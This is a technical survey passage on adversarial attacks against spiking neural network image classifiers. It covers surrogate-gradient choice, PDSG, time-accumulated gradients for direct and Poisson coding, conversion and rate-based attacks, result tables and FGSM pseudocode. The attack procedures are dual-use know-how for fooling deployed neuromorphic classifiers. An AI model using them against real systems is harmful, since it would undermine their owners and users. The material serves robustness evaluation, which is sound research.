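*MPD-SGR* defends a network by shaping the distribution of membrane potentials during training so that fewer of them fall where the surrogate gradient is nonzero. This moves neurons away from the threshold, which should make them harder to switch. It also leaves less gradient for an attacker who uses the same surrogate, so either effect could explain a weaker attack.

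### The attacker's choice

The surrogate shapes the weights during training, but the trained SNN classifies without it, so a chip that runs the SNN does not need to store it. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* therefore uses a threat model in which the attacker obtains a neuromorphic device and learns the weights, architecture and spiking rule, but not the surrogate. These details would fully determine the input gradient of an ANN, but the attacker still has to choose a backward function for an SNN.

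An attacker who knows the training surrogate need not use it, because training needs a surrogate that leads to good weights, while an attack needs one that predicts how changing the input affects the trained network. Many evaluations have reused the training surrogate anyway, a practice that Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, call naive. They attacked each image several times, using rectangular, triangular and exponential surrogates of various widths and heights, along with other approximations, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt fooled the network. One SNN they tested had been trained by other researchers with SNN-RAT, a robust training method, and had a published accuracy of 21.16% on CIFAR-10 under 7-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Özdenizci and Legenstein confirmed that result with the original attack, but their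 set of attacks lowered the accuracy to 13.47%. Part of such a drop comes from having more attempts.

### "Attacking the Spike"

*Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) compared seven surrogates, including the four shapes above, by changing only the surrogate in the backward pass and leaving the forward pass unchanged. The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each test used images that the network had classified correctly, with 1,000 from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or 2,000 from ImageNet. Budgets ranged from 0.0062 to 0.031 (about 8/255).

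The table gives attack success rates for four of the undefended networks. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 weight layers, and the two ResNets have shortcut connections. The CIFAR-10 columns use ε = 0.031. The ImageNet column uses ε = 0.0062, because attacks with most of the surrogates succeed on nearly every image at the larger ε.

| Surrogate | Converted VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Directly trained VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Spiking ResNet-18, ImageNet |
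|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 67.8% |
| Gaussian | 93.1% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 59.4% |
| Triangular | 93.5% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 60.4% |
| Rectangular | 90.2% | 75.1% | 85.1% | 35.1% |
| Sigmoid | 41.7% | 78.8% | 64.3% | 54.0% |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5% | 17.4% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8% | 19.6% | 85.9% | 70.4% |

The directly trained VGG-16 would appear fairly robust if tested only with the fast sigmoid, because the attack fails on 82.6% of the images. With the arctangent, the attack fails on 5.4%. The arctangent was the most reliable choice overall, but no surrogate was best in every case. The piecewise exponential had the lowest success rate on the converted VGG-16 and the highest on the ImageNet network.

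Xu and colleagues compared one curve of each shape, so their table does not separate the effect of shape from that of width. Width may explain some of the failures. The derivative of a standard sigmoid falls only from 0.25 at the threshold to 0.20 at a distance of 1, while that of the arctangent with k = 2 falls from 1 to 0.09.

The choice of surrogate also mattered for networks with adversarial training. One such training method, HIRE, adds adversarial noise between groups of time steps. On CIFAR-100, Auto-PGD fooled a HIRE-trained network on 26.2% of images with the worst surrogate, 68.0% with HIRE's own spike-time surrogate, and 95.9% with the best, a triangular one. On CIFAR-10, HIRE's own surrogate did best, at 98.5%. A network that Xu and colleagues trained with extra images from a diffusion model was harder to fool, but the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 still ranged from 34.1%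 to 56.0% depending on the surrogate. Surrogates made almost no difference for a method called TIC, because even the worst fooled its network on over 99% of images.

Xu and colleagues designed an attack that, at every iteration, takes a trial step with each available surrogate gradient and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The attacker can check this because the forward pass is exact. They report a threefold improvement over Auto-PGD on groups of adversarially trained SNNs. However, the attack also mixes the gradients of several networks, so the improvement can't be attributed to switching surrogates alone.

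### Fitting the width to the network

A fixed width suits some layers better than others. A window of half-width 1 covers nearly every neuron in a layer whose potentials lie close together, but only a few in a layer whose potentials spread over ten units. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* therefore introduced the potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG), which sets the width from the potentials.

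The derivation starts from a method for estimating slopes without derivatives. Draw a random number z, move the potential up by zh and down by zh, and compare the two outputs of the step function H, which is 1 for zero and above and 0 below:

G = z · [H(u + zh − θ) − H(u − zh − θ)] / (2h)

If the threshold lies between the two shifted potentials, G equals |z|/(2h), and otherwise it is zero. Averaging over all z gives a usable slope even though H has none. If z follows a standard normal distribution and the step h equals the standard deviation σ of the membrane potential, the average is

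φ(u) = exp(−(u − θ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

This method also uses the Gaussian surrogate, but with a measured width, σ. The attacker computes σ separately for each channel of a layer, over all time steps, while the network processes the input.

The argument assumes that membrane potentials follow a normal distribution and that this distribution stays the same under attack. The paper justifies the second assumption by saying that a large change in firing rates would show up in the chip's power consumption. Even under these assumptions, z has a mean of zero only for neurons whose potential is close to the layer's average. Most neurons fire far less than half the time, so that average lies well below the threshold. The derivation is therefore least secure for neurons near the threshold, which matter most.

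The paper corrects for this by moving the peak to the right:

φ(u) = exp(−(u − θ − 0.5σ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Without the shift, most of the gradient falls on neurons just below the threshold because there are more of them. The attack then mostly causes new spikes and rarely removes existing ones. For θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the shift lowers the surrogate at a potential of 0.7 from 0.67 to 0.44 and raises it at 1.4 from 0.58 to 0.76. The size of the shift is an empirical choice. In the paper's tests, attack success rose as the shift grew, then fell when the shift became too large.

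### Measured gains

The clearest test of PDSG uses FGSM. The researchers trained a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 several times with different surrogates, then attacked each version at ε = 8/255, computing the gradient with each of five fixed surrogates and with PDSG. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Training surrogate | Attack with the same surrogate | Best fixed surrogate | PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|
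| Rectangular, a = 0.5 | 29.25% | 65.35% | 79.85% |
| Rectangular, a = 1 | 52.36% | 68.56% | 79.56% |
| Rectangular, a = 2 | 73.03% | 73.03% | 84.68% |
| Triangular, γ = 1 | 36.31% | 68.09% | 79.77% |
| Arctangent, k = 2 | 66.91% | 66.91% | 82.07% |

The choice of surrogate affected the attack much more than it affected training. Clean accuracy varied only between 93.25% and 95.01% across these five networks. Against the network trained with a = 1, however, changing only the half-width of the attacker's rectangle from 0.5 to 1 to 2 increased the attack's success rate from 27.20% to 52.36% to 64.13%. PDSG beat the best fixed surrogate by 11 to 15 percentage points in every row, without using any information about the training surrogate.

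The attacker's choice of surrogate gradient can distort a comparison between networks. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports FGSM results in its supplement for ResNet-18 networks with different leak factors. With the training surrogate, the attack success rate was 63.79% at λ = 0.25 but only 40.57% at λ = 1, so removing the leak appeared to make the network considerably harder to attack. With PDSG, the rates were 82.88% and 77.98%, and most of the difference disappeared.

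Iterative attacks depend less on the surrogate when the budget is large. At ε = 8/255, PGD fooled the ResNet-18 on 99.81% of images with the training surrogate and 100% with PDSG, probably because PGD's later steps can correct errors in the first gradient.

PDSG's best-known result is 100% attack success on ImageNet, using PGD at ε = 8/255 against a spiking transformer with 84.28% clean accuracy and four time steps. The training surrogate reached 99.89% in the same test, so PDSG added almost nothing there. It helped FGSM much more at the same ε, raising success from 56.29% to 79.71%. At ε = 2/255, PDSG improved FGSM from 47.52% to 54.89%, but did worse than the training surrogate under PGD, with 87.43% against 90.01%. HART, a competing gradient that combines firing rates with spike timing, beat PDSG in both tests at the smaller ε.

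PDSG's advantage also shrinks for other kinds of input. Under FGSM at 8/255, it raised attack success from 28.92% to 32.59% on a Poisson-coded network and from 41.37% to 42.39% on event-camera frames with whole-number counts. For binary frames, the paper adds a separate sparse attack. Measuring σ takes time, so an FGSM attack on one CIFAR-10 image took 0.55 seconds with PDSG, compared with 0.33 seconds with the training surrogate.

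PDSG's rule for the width is one of several alternatives to a fixed surrogate. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) uses firing rates instead of individual spikes. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the surrogate's sharpness as the attack proceeds.

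## Accumulating the gradient over time steps

With a surrogate gradient, backpropagation returns a derivative for every input value at every time step, but the attacker can change each value of a still image only once. FGSM therefore uses the sum of each value's derivatives over all time steps, called the time-accumulated gradient. Under direct coding, this sum follows from the chain rule alone, while Poisson coding requires one more approximation.

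### Direct coding

Let x[t] be the copy of the image that enters the network at step t. The unrolled network is then a function of T separate inputs, and a small change δ[t] to each copy changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ Σₜ Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ[t]) · δᵢ[t]

where i runs over the input values. Under direct coding all copies are the same image, so shifting value i by δᵢ shifts it by δᵢ in every copy. The shift no longer depends on t, and the formula simplifies to

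ΔL ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · Gᵢ, with Gᵢ = Σₜ ∂L/∂xᵢ[t]

Gᵢ is the time-accumulated gradient for input value i. The loss is again approximately a linear function of one perturbation δ, as in a conventional network, so the derivation of FGSM applies unchanged:

x_adv = min(1, max(0, x + ε · sign(G)))

After summing the gradients over the time steps, the attacker takes the sign once and multiplies it by ε once. The altered image then enters the network at all T steps, just as the original did.

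BPTT already includes each copy's effect on later steps. In the notation of its recursion, the derivative for the copy at step t is (W¹)ᵀ e¹[t], where W¹ holds the first layer's weights and e¹[t] is the error at its membrane potentials. The weights are the same at every step, so the attacker can add the errors before passing them back to the pixels:

G = Σₜ (W¹)ᵀ e¹[t] = (W¹)ᵀ Σₜ e¹[t]

The weight gradient used in training is also a sum over time steps. *A2SG* (2026), a paper on surrogate gradients, describes how each term in this sum multiplies a step's error by the spikes that arrived at that step instead of by the weights.

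### One neuron by hand

For example, a single LIF neuron might have a constant input of 0.6, a weight of 1, λ = 0.5, θ = 1 and T = 3. Its potential starts at zero and rises to 0.6, then 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.9, then 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.05. The neuron spikes once, at the third step, so its firing rate is 1/3.

The attacker uses a rectangular surrogate with a height of 1 and a half-width of 0.5. All three potentials lie within 0.5 of the threshold, so the surrogate equals 1 at every step. The calculation leaves the reset out of the gradient to keep the arithmetic short. Each copy of the input then contributes to the gradient through its effect on the potential at its own time step and at all later ones.

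| Step | Potential | Surrogate | Effect of this step's copy on potentials 1, 2 and 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |

The contributions add up to 4.25, which is the gradient of the spike count, so the gradient of the firing rate is 4.25/3, or about 1.42. Suppose that the neuron stands for the correct class and that the loss is minus its firing rate. The gradient of the loss is then −1.42. Because this is negative, FGSM at ε = 8/255 lowers the input from 0.6 to about 0.569. The potentials become 0.569, 0.853 and 0.995. The last one no longer reaches the threshold, so the spike disappears.

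The linear approximation predicted an increase in loss of 1.42 × 8/255, or about 0.044, but the loss rose by 0.333 because a whole spike vanished. The surrogate gradient underestimated the size of the effect by a factor of more than seven, but it gave the correct direction, which is all that FGSM uses.

Including a hard reset in the gradient lowers the contributions to 1.21, 1.05 and 1.00, for a total of 3.26. They fall because the surrogate assigns a slope to potentials below the threshold, and an extra spike there would have erased charge that carries over to later steps. The sign stays the same in this example, but in a full network, with many paths of mixed signs, leaving out the reset can change the sign for some pixels.

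### Sums, averages and votes

Some papers average the gradients over time instead of adding them. *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks based on time-averaged gradients as the usual practice for SNNs. FGSM gives the same result either way, because it uses only the gradient's sign, and dividing the sum by the number of time steps T doesn't change its sign. In the example above, the total of 4.25 and the average of 1.42 per step lead to the same perturbed input.

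Taking the sign of the derivative at each time step and then a majority vote can give a different result from summing the derivatives and taking the sign of the sum. Suppose one pixel value has the derivatives +0.9, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1 at four time steps. Their sum is +0.3, so FGSM raises the pixel, and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.3ε. A majority vote ignores the size of each derivative, so the three negative signs outweigh the positive one and the pixel is lowered, which reduces the predicted loss by 0.3ε.

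An implementation makes this mistake if it computes an FGSM step of ε/T at every time step and adds the results. In the example, this moves the pixel by −ε/2, which is in the wrong direction and uses only half the budget. Using the full ε at every step is worse, because a pixel whose derivatives all have the same sign would move by Tε.

Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021) add signs in this way on purpose in *HIRE-SNN*, a method for adversarial training. They divide the T training steps into equal periods, usually two. After each period they compute an input gradient, add a small multiple of its sign to the running perturbation, and clip the total. They also update the weights between periods, so each sign comes from a slightly different network. This produces varied noisy images without adding training time, but the resulting perturbation does not approximate the sign of the time-accumulated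 gradient. Their evaluation uses ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks.

### When time steps disagree

If a pixel value's derivatives at different time steps have opposite signs, they partly cancel when summed. In the example, an attacker who could alter each of the four copies separately would gain 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.5 per unit of ε, but one who must shift all the copies together gains only 0.3. For a still image, the smaller gain reflects a real limit on the attacker rather than a defect of the method, because the attacker cannot brighten the pixel at step 1 and darken it at step 2. Xu, Gu and colleagues' attack uses the gradients of individual time steps, which raises the question of what an attacker is allowed to change.

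Cancellation also makes the sign of the sum sensitive to errors in the surrogate. If the surrogate underestimated the first derivative by 40%, the sum would be 0.54 − 0.6 = −0.06, and FGSM would move the pixel the wrong way. The same relative error would not change the sign if all four derivatives were positive. Each wrong sign weakens the attack only slightly when the true sum is close to zero, but these losses can add up over thousands of pixels.

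How well the gradients from different time steps agree depends on the network. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between these gradients in a spiking ResNet-19 on CIFAR-100. The gradient from the first step conflicted strongly with those from later steps, and a method for setting the initial membrane potential removed most of the conflict. Because the paper measured gradients for training, its results do not show how much cancellation occurs in an input gradient. They do make the first step a likely source of cancellation, since neurons that start from zero potential respond differently from neurons that already hold charge.

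*Breaking Gradient Temporal Collinearity for Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Zhang et al., 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which direct coding produces gradients that point in nearly the same direction at every step. The proposed defence adds structured, orthogonal kernels to the input layer to make the steps differ more, and Zhang et al. report better robustness on image benchmarks.

This is plausible because four identical gradients of length 1 add up to a gradient of length 4, while four at right angles to each other add up to one of length 2. The perturbation is the same size in both cases, but it can raise the loss less when the summed gradient is shorter, at least in the linear approximation.

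### The algorithm for Poisson coding

Under Poisson coding the network receives random spikes, and the chain rule stops at the comparison between each pixel and its random number. Sharmin and colleagues avoid this comparison by treating the average of the spike train as the input. If X₁ to X_T are the spike images for the T steps, the average is

X_rate = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T) / T

Their algorithm takes an image X, its correct label and a trained SNN, and proceeds as follows:

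1. Set an accumulator A to zero. It has the shape of the first convolutional layer's output, with one entry for each neuron in that layer.
2. Encode X as spikes, run the SNN for T steps, and compute the loss from the summed output.
3. Backpropagate with a surrogate gradient. At every time step, add the gradient at the first layer's membrane potentials to A.
4. Convolve A with the first layer's kernel rotated by 180 degrees. The result has the shape of the image.
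5. Take the sign of each entry.
6. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to X.

The published listing puts the forward and backward passes inside the same loop over time steps. Because the loss depends on the outputs of all steps together, an implementation must finish the forward pass before starting the backward pass.

The algorithm accumulates the gradient at the first layer rather than at the pixels, then carries the total back through the weights once. The formula for direct coding uses the same rearrangement. The algorithm's last line changes the original image, not the spikes. When the attacker later tests the altered image, the encoder draws new random spikes from it.

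#### Why the kernel turns by 180 degrees

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of inputs. In one dimension, with a kernel (a, b, c), output i is

yᵢ = a·xᵢ₋₁ + b·xᵢ + c·xᵢ₊₁

Input xᵢ therefore appears in three outputs. It is the right-hand neighbour in yᵢ₋₁, the centre in yᵢ and the left-hand neighbour in yᵢ₊₁. If g is the gradient at the outputs, the gradient at the input is

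∂L/∂xᵢ = c·gᵢ₋₁ + b·gᵢ + a·gᵢ₊₁

which is a convolution of g with the reversed kernel (c, b, a). In two dimensions the reversal applies both horizontally and vertically, and together these amount to a rotation by 180 degrees. Sharmin and colleagues derive this for a 3 × 3 kernel with one pixel of padding by writing out the individual terms.

Omitting the kernel rotation can flip the sign of the input gradient, which makes FGSM move the pixel the wrong way. For example, with the kernel (0.2, 0.5, −0.3) and output gradients of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1, the correct input gradient is −0.15 − 0.05 + 0.02 = −0.18, but the unrotated kernel gives 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.03 = +0.02. Automatic differentiation software performs the rotation itself, so the step matters mainly to someone who writes the backward pass by hand.

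#### The two approximations

The algorithm replaces two derivatives that do not exist in a usable form. In the hidden layers, it replaces the derivative of the spike with a surrogate gradient. At the input, it assumes that the image is approximately equal to the average spike image, X_rate, and uses the gradient with respect to X_rate as the gradient with respect to the pixels.

The input approximation is rough for individual pixels. For a pixel of brightness 0.7, the standard deviation of the observed rate falls below a perturbation of 8/255 only after more than 200 steps. An attack can still succeed because the encoder's errors are independent across pixels and mostly cancel, whereas the perturbation shifts each pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

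To justify the method, Sharmin and colleagues consider an IF neuron with a soft reset. After T steps its potential equals all the charge it has received, minus θ for each of its n spikes:

X_conv1 = T · (X_rate ∗ W) − nθ

Here W is the first layer's kernel and ∗ is convolution. They assume that nθ has a negligible derivative and obtain

∂L/∂X_rate ≈ T · (∂L/∂X_conv1 ∗ W_rotated)

The factor T is positive, so it has no effect on the sign.

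The assumption about nθ is questionable because n grows with the input, even though its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, since n is a whole number. An IF neuron with a threshold of 1 and a constant weighted input of 0.4 receives 4 units of charge in ten steps and loses all of it in 4 spikes. With an input of 0.5, it receives 5 units and loses them in 5 spikes. The final potential is zero in both cases, so between these two inputs the neglected change in nθ cancels the entire effect of the larger input.

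The algorithm does not depend on this argument. It sums the gradients at every time step instead of using only the final potential, and those gradients include the effect of the charge on the neuron's spikes. BPTT also accounts for leak, which the derivation omits even though most of the directly trained networks in the paper had λ = 0.99.

### Setting the encoder's derivative to 1

A straight-through estimator leads to the same perturbation more simply. This technique keeps a non-differentiable operation in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass. Applied to the Poisson encoder, it means that the network receives random spikes as usual, but the attacker sets the derivative of each spike with respect to its pixel to 1. The gradient then becomes

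∂L/∂xᵢ = Σₜ (∂L/∂sᵢ[t]) · (∂sᵢ[t]/∂xᵢ) ≈ Σₜ ∂L/∂sᵢ[t]

where sᵢ[t] is the input spike of pixel i at step t. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* handles Poisson coding in this way and notes that the procedure is mathematically equivalent to Sharmin and colleagues' algorithm and produces the same adversarial examples.

The value of 1 comes from the encoder's average behaviour. A pixel's expected spike equals its brightness x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. The estimator uses this constant slope in place of the rare jumps that occur in a single run. If the random numbers stay the same, brightening a pixel by 8/255 adds a spike at any given step with a probability of about 3%, so over ten steps the pixel's spike train stays exactly the same about 73% of the time.

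The accumulated gradient is still an approximation computed from one random spike train, not the gradient of the average loss over all possible spike trains. The two would agree if the loss were a linear function of the input spikes, but in a real network another spike train can change the gradient's sign at some pixels. Using more time steps reduces this noise. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a Poisson-coded VGG-11 that normally used 16 steps, *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* computed the gradient over 32 steps, and the success rate of FGSM with BPTT rose from 55.0% to 56.8%. Doubling the steps for a direct-coded network, which has no encoder noise, changed the rate only from 86.3% to 86.1%.

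The same estimator works for encoders between the two common types. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, multiply each pixel by a whole number N, round the result up or down at random, and divide by N again. The probability of rounding up equals the fractional part, so the average is always the original pixel value. With N = 2, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1.4, so the encoder outputs 1 with a probability of 0.4 and 0.5 with a probability of 0.6, which averages 0.7. With N = 1 the method is Poisson coding, and with N = 255 it is direct coding, because it reproduces an 8-bit image exactly. The derivative of the average is 1 for every N, but only direct coding makes the value exact.

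### Does the input approximation weaken the attack?

Kim and colleagues found that networks with Poisson coding kept up to about 20% higher accuracy under attack than networks with direct coding. They generated the attacks with Sharmin and colleagues' method and attributed the difference to its approximation of the encoder gradient, which they believe makes the attack ineffective. Kundu and colleagues likewise suggest that attacks work better on direct coding because it needs no approximation at the input. If this were the whole explanation, networks with Poisson coding would only appear more robust because the attacks on them were weaker.

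Experiments by Liu and colleagues provide a partial check. They trained a spiking VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with each of three encoders and T = 8, then attacked each version at ε = 8/255 with RFGSM, a variant of FGSM that begins with a small random step. The white-box figures come from the strongest of several gradient approximations. For the transfer attack, they computed the adversarial examples on a separately trained network with direct coding. The table gives accuracies.

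| Encoder | Clean images | White-box RFGSM | Transferred RFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct coding | 90.85% | 0.02% | 8.23% |
| Random rounding, N = 2 | 87.36% | 9.53% | 60.56% |
| Poisson coding | 81.67% | 18.07% | 61.97% |

The Poisson network resists the transferred examples far better than the direct-coded network does. A poor encoder gradient cannot be the reason, because the transferred examples were generated without the Poisson encoder's derivative. Part of the gap may arise because the direct-coded target resembles the network that produced the examples, but the encoder's noise probably also weakens the perturbation itself. The white-box attack reduces the Poisson network's accuracy from 81.67% to 18.07%, so the approximate gradient it uses is still quite useful.

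The accumulated gradient is probably not as good as it could be. In Sharmin and colleagues' transfer tests with Poisson-coded SNNs, FGSM examples from an ANN lowered a directly trained SNN's accuracy to 21.5%, while examples from another directly trained SNN lowered it only to 32.9%. One would expect the more similar network to supply the stronger examples. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, PGD with BPTT fooled the 16-step Poisson network on 51.9% of images, compared with 55.0% for FGSM, even though repeated steps should help an attacker whose gradients are reliable.

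### The complete procedure

The following pseudocode covers both kinds of coding. It takes the loss from summed output scores, the most convenient choice for the backward pass.

```
input:  image x with values from 0 to 1, correct label y,
        trained SNN with T time steps, budget eps

reset every membrane potential to zero
scores = 0

for t = 1 to T:
    s[t] = encode(x)              # direct: x itself
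                                  # Poisson: new random spikes
    scores = scores + SNN(s[t])   # potentials carry over

loss = cross_entropy(scores, y)

run BPTT from t = T back to t = 1, using a surrogate gradient,
    to obtain the gradient of the loss for each s[t]

G = 0
for t = 1 to T:
    G = G + gradient for s[t]     # encoder derivative set to 1

x_adv = clip(x + eps * sign(G), 0, 1)

reset every membrane potential to zero
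run the SNN on encode(x_adv) for T steps and record its class
```

With automatic differentiation, the programmer does not have to write the second loop, because the software adds the gradients of all inputs s[t] that come from the same variable x. For Poisson coding, the programmer has to define the straight-through rule explicitly, since the comparison with random numbers would otherwise block the gradient.

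### Zero gradients and leftover charge

The gradient can be zero even after accumulation over time if the surrogate is narrow. In the one-neuron example, a half-width of 0.04 would exclude all three potentials, including 1.05, although a shift of 8/255 is enough to remove the spike. A zero gradient is less likely with several time steps, because a potential near the threshold at any step can supply a gradient, but it is still possible.

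*Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020) identified vanishing gradients as one of the main obstacles to attacking SNNs. For binary inputs, it added a procedure that flips some spikes when the gradient gives no direction. For still images, a simple check is to count the entries of G that are exactly zero. If all of them are, the cause may be a narrow surrogate, a loss that has rounded to zero, or an encoder that the software doesn't pass gradients through.

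Leftover charge can also hide a successful attack. Each image must start with the same membrane potentials, normally zero, but SNN software often keeps the potentials until the programmer resets them. In the one-neuron example, the attacked neuron never spikes and ends with a potential of 0.995. If the evaluation presents the perturbed input again without resetting this potential, the first new potential is 0.5 · 0.995 + 0.569 = 1.066, and the neuron spikes immediately. With a hard reset after the spike, the next two potentials are 0.569 and 0.853, so the firing rate is 1/3, the same as for the clean input. The evaluation would record a failed attack, even though the perturbation works when the network starts from rest.

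The programmer therefore has to reset the network before computing the gradient, before classifying the adversarial image, and before moving on to the next image. In an iterative attack, the programmer has to reset it for every iteration.

### Memory and time

BPTT processes the time steps in reverse order and uses the membrane potentials at each step to evaluate the surrogate. *Spatio-Temporal Decoupled Learning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the software must therefore store the potentials of every layer at every time step, so memory grows with T. Training also requires each layer's incoming spikes to compute the weight gradients. An attacker holds the weights fixed and can avoid storing these spikes if the software allows it.

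A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons has 65,536 potentials, which take up about 0.26 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing them for one image takes about 2 megabytes over eight time steps, and would take about 655 megabytes over the 2,500 steps of Sharmin and colleagues' converted networks, for this layer alone. Attacking fewer images at once reduces the total, as does storing only some of the potentials and recomputing the rest during the backward pass.

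Running time also grows with T. In *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that this delay makes the usual FGSM- and PGD-style attacks impractical in real time. They observe that the early steps mostly charge the neurons, so an attacker can calculate those potentials in advance and reuse them. With this and other techniques, they report up to 56.6% less delay in white-box attacks at a comparable success rate. The reused potentials are a deliberate approximation, unlike charge accidentally left over from the previous image.

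### Time steps and attack iterations

The time-accumulated gradient adds derivatives across time steps for one fixed image, within a single backward pass. "Accumulate" can also refer to the iterations of an attack. PGD adds up many small perturbations, and some of its variants keep a running average of gradients from past iterations. Those gradients are computed on different images, because the attacker changes the image after every iteration.

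With T = 8, FGSM on an SNN runs the network for eight time steps, sums the eight derivatives for each pixel value, and then takes the sign of the sum. PGD with seven iterations repeats this seven times, taking the sign after each complete sum, so it needs 56 forward time steps plus the backward passes. Sharmin and colleagues used seven iterations with a step size of 2/255 on networks with 100 to 200 time steps, which requires 700 to 1,400 forward time steps per image.

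Some software adds each new gradient to the one already in memory. This is convenient for summing over time steps, but the programmer must clear the stored gradient before the next PGD iteration. Otherwise the second iteration uses the gradients of two different images, the third uses those of three, and the attack follows increasingly outdated directions. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it would not reveal the error if the memory started empty.

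## Other ways to handle time in the gradient

BPTT stores the membrane potentials of every time step and backpropagates through every link between steps. This takes memory and time, and each link depends on an approximate surrogate gradient. Researchers have tried gradients that use less temporal information, and attacks based on some of these fool directly trained SNNs more often than attacks based on BPTT.

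### The conversion attack

One early method removes time from the gradient. *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019) avoids differentiating through spikes by computing the attack on a conventional network. The attacker builds an ANN with the same layout as the SNN, copies the SNN's weights into it, and uses ReLUs in place of the spiking neurons. If the SNN was converted from an ANN, the attacker also rescales the weights to account for the thresholds. The attacker then applies ordinary FGSM to the new ANN, with the average of the Poisson spike images, X_rate, as input.

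This conversion attack keeps the weights and the average input but drops the spikes, thresholds, leak and resets. It takes about as much computation as FGSM on an ANN.

A ReLU approximates an IF neuron with soft reset reasonably well, but a leaky neuron poorly. With λ = 0.5 and θ = 1, a constant input of 0.4 brings the leaky neuron's potential close to 0.8 but never makes it spike, while a ReLU outputs 0.4 and passes the whole gradient back. At an input above 1, the leaky neuron spikes at every step, so more input cannot raise its firing rate, but the ReLU still has a slope of 1.

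On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, white-box FGSM lowered the accuracy of an ANN by 27.8 percentage points. The conversion attack lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for a converted SNN and 35.5 points for a directly trained one. Adversarial examples computed from SNNs also transferred better than those from the ANN, and the 2019 paper concluded that SNNs produce stronger attacks.

A year later, Sharmin and colleagues found the opposite in their transfer tests with the BPTT algorithm. Examples from an ANN were stronger, whether the target was an SNN or another ANN. The reversal may be partly due to the earlier procedure, which, as published, adds the perturbation to X_rate instead of the original image, so the adversarial input also contains the encoder's noise. Over the 70 time steps of the directly trained network, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a pixel of medium brightness, nearly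 twice the perturbation budget of 8/255.

A later variant uses the real SNN in the forward pass and ReLUs only in the backward pass. Özdenizci and Legenstein include it in their set of attacks, along with two other simple ways to compute the gradient. One applies the straight-through estimator to every neuron, setting the derivative of each spike to 1. The other, backward pass through rate (BPTR), takes the derivative from each neuron's average firing rate and does not accumulate gradients through time.

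### Shuffling the spikes

Replacing spike trains with averages makes sense if the network's layers communicate through firing rates. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* tests whether they do by randomly reordering each neuron's output spikes before they reach the next layer. A neuron that spiked at steps 1, 4 and 7 still sends three spikes, but at random steps. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs. All the networks are VGG-11s trained on CIFAR-10, except the last, which classifies CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of that dataset.

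| Network | T | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted, λ = 1, soft reset | 16 | 93.25% | 93.36% |
| Directly trained, λ = 1, soft reset | 8 | 92.75% | 92.09% |
| Directly trained, λ = 1, hard reset | 8 | 93.06% | 92.21% |
| Directly trained, λ = 0.9, hard reset | 8 | 93.03% | 92.55% |
| Directly trained, λ = 0.5, hard reset | 8 | 91.48% | 91.23% |
| Directly trained on event data, λ = 0.9, hard reset | 10 | 77.00% | 75.40% |

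No network lost more than 1.6 percentage points. The researchers concluded that firing rates carry most of the information in these networks, even in the one trained on event data, and designed an attack based on those rates.

### Rate gradient approximation

The rate gradient approximation (RGA) runs the SNN forward as usual and records two averages over time for each neuron: its firing rate r and its weighted input I. The backward pass uses only these averages. If f is a function that turns average input into firing rate, then

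∂L/∂rˡ⁻¹ = (Wˡ)ᵀ [f′(Iˡ) · ∂L/∂rˡ]

where r⁰ is the image. This is ordinary backpropagation through a conventional network whose activation function is f. The attacker still has to choose f, because the spiking network has no single function of this kind.

The choice starts from a neuron with constant input. If a LIF neuron's potential starts at zero, then after t steps without a spike it is

u[t] = I · (1 − λᵗ) / (1 − λ)

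The neuron spikes at the first step n at which u[n] reaches θ. With a hard reset it then starts again from zero, so its firing rate is 1/n:

r = 1 / ⌈log_λ(1 − (1 − λ)θ/I)⌉

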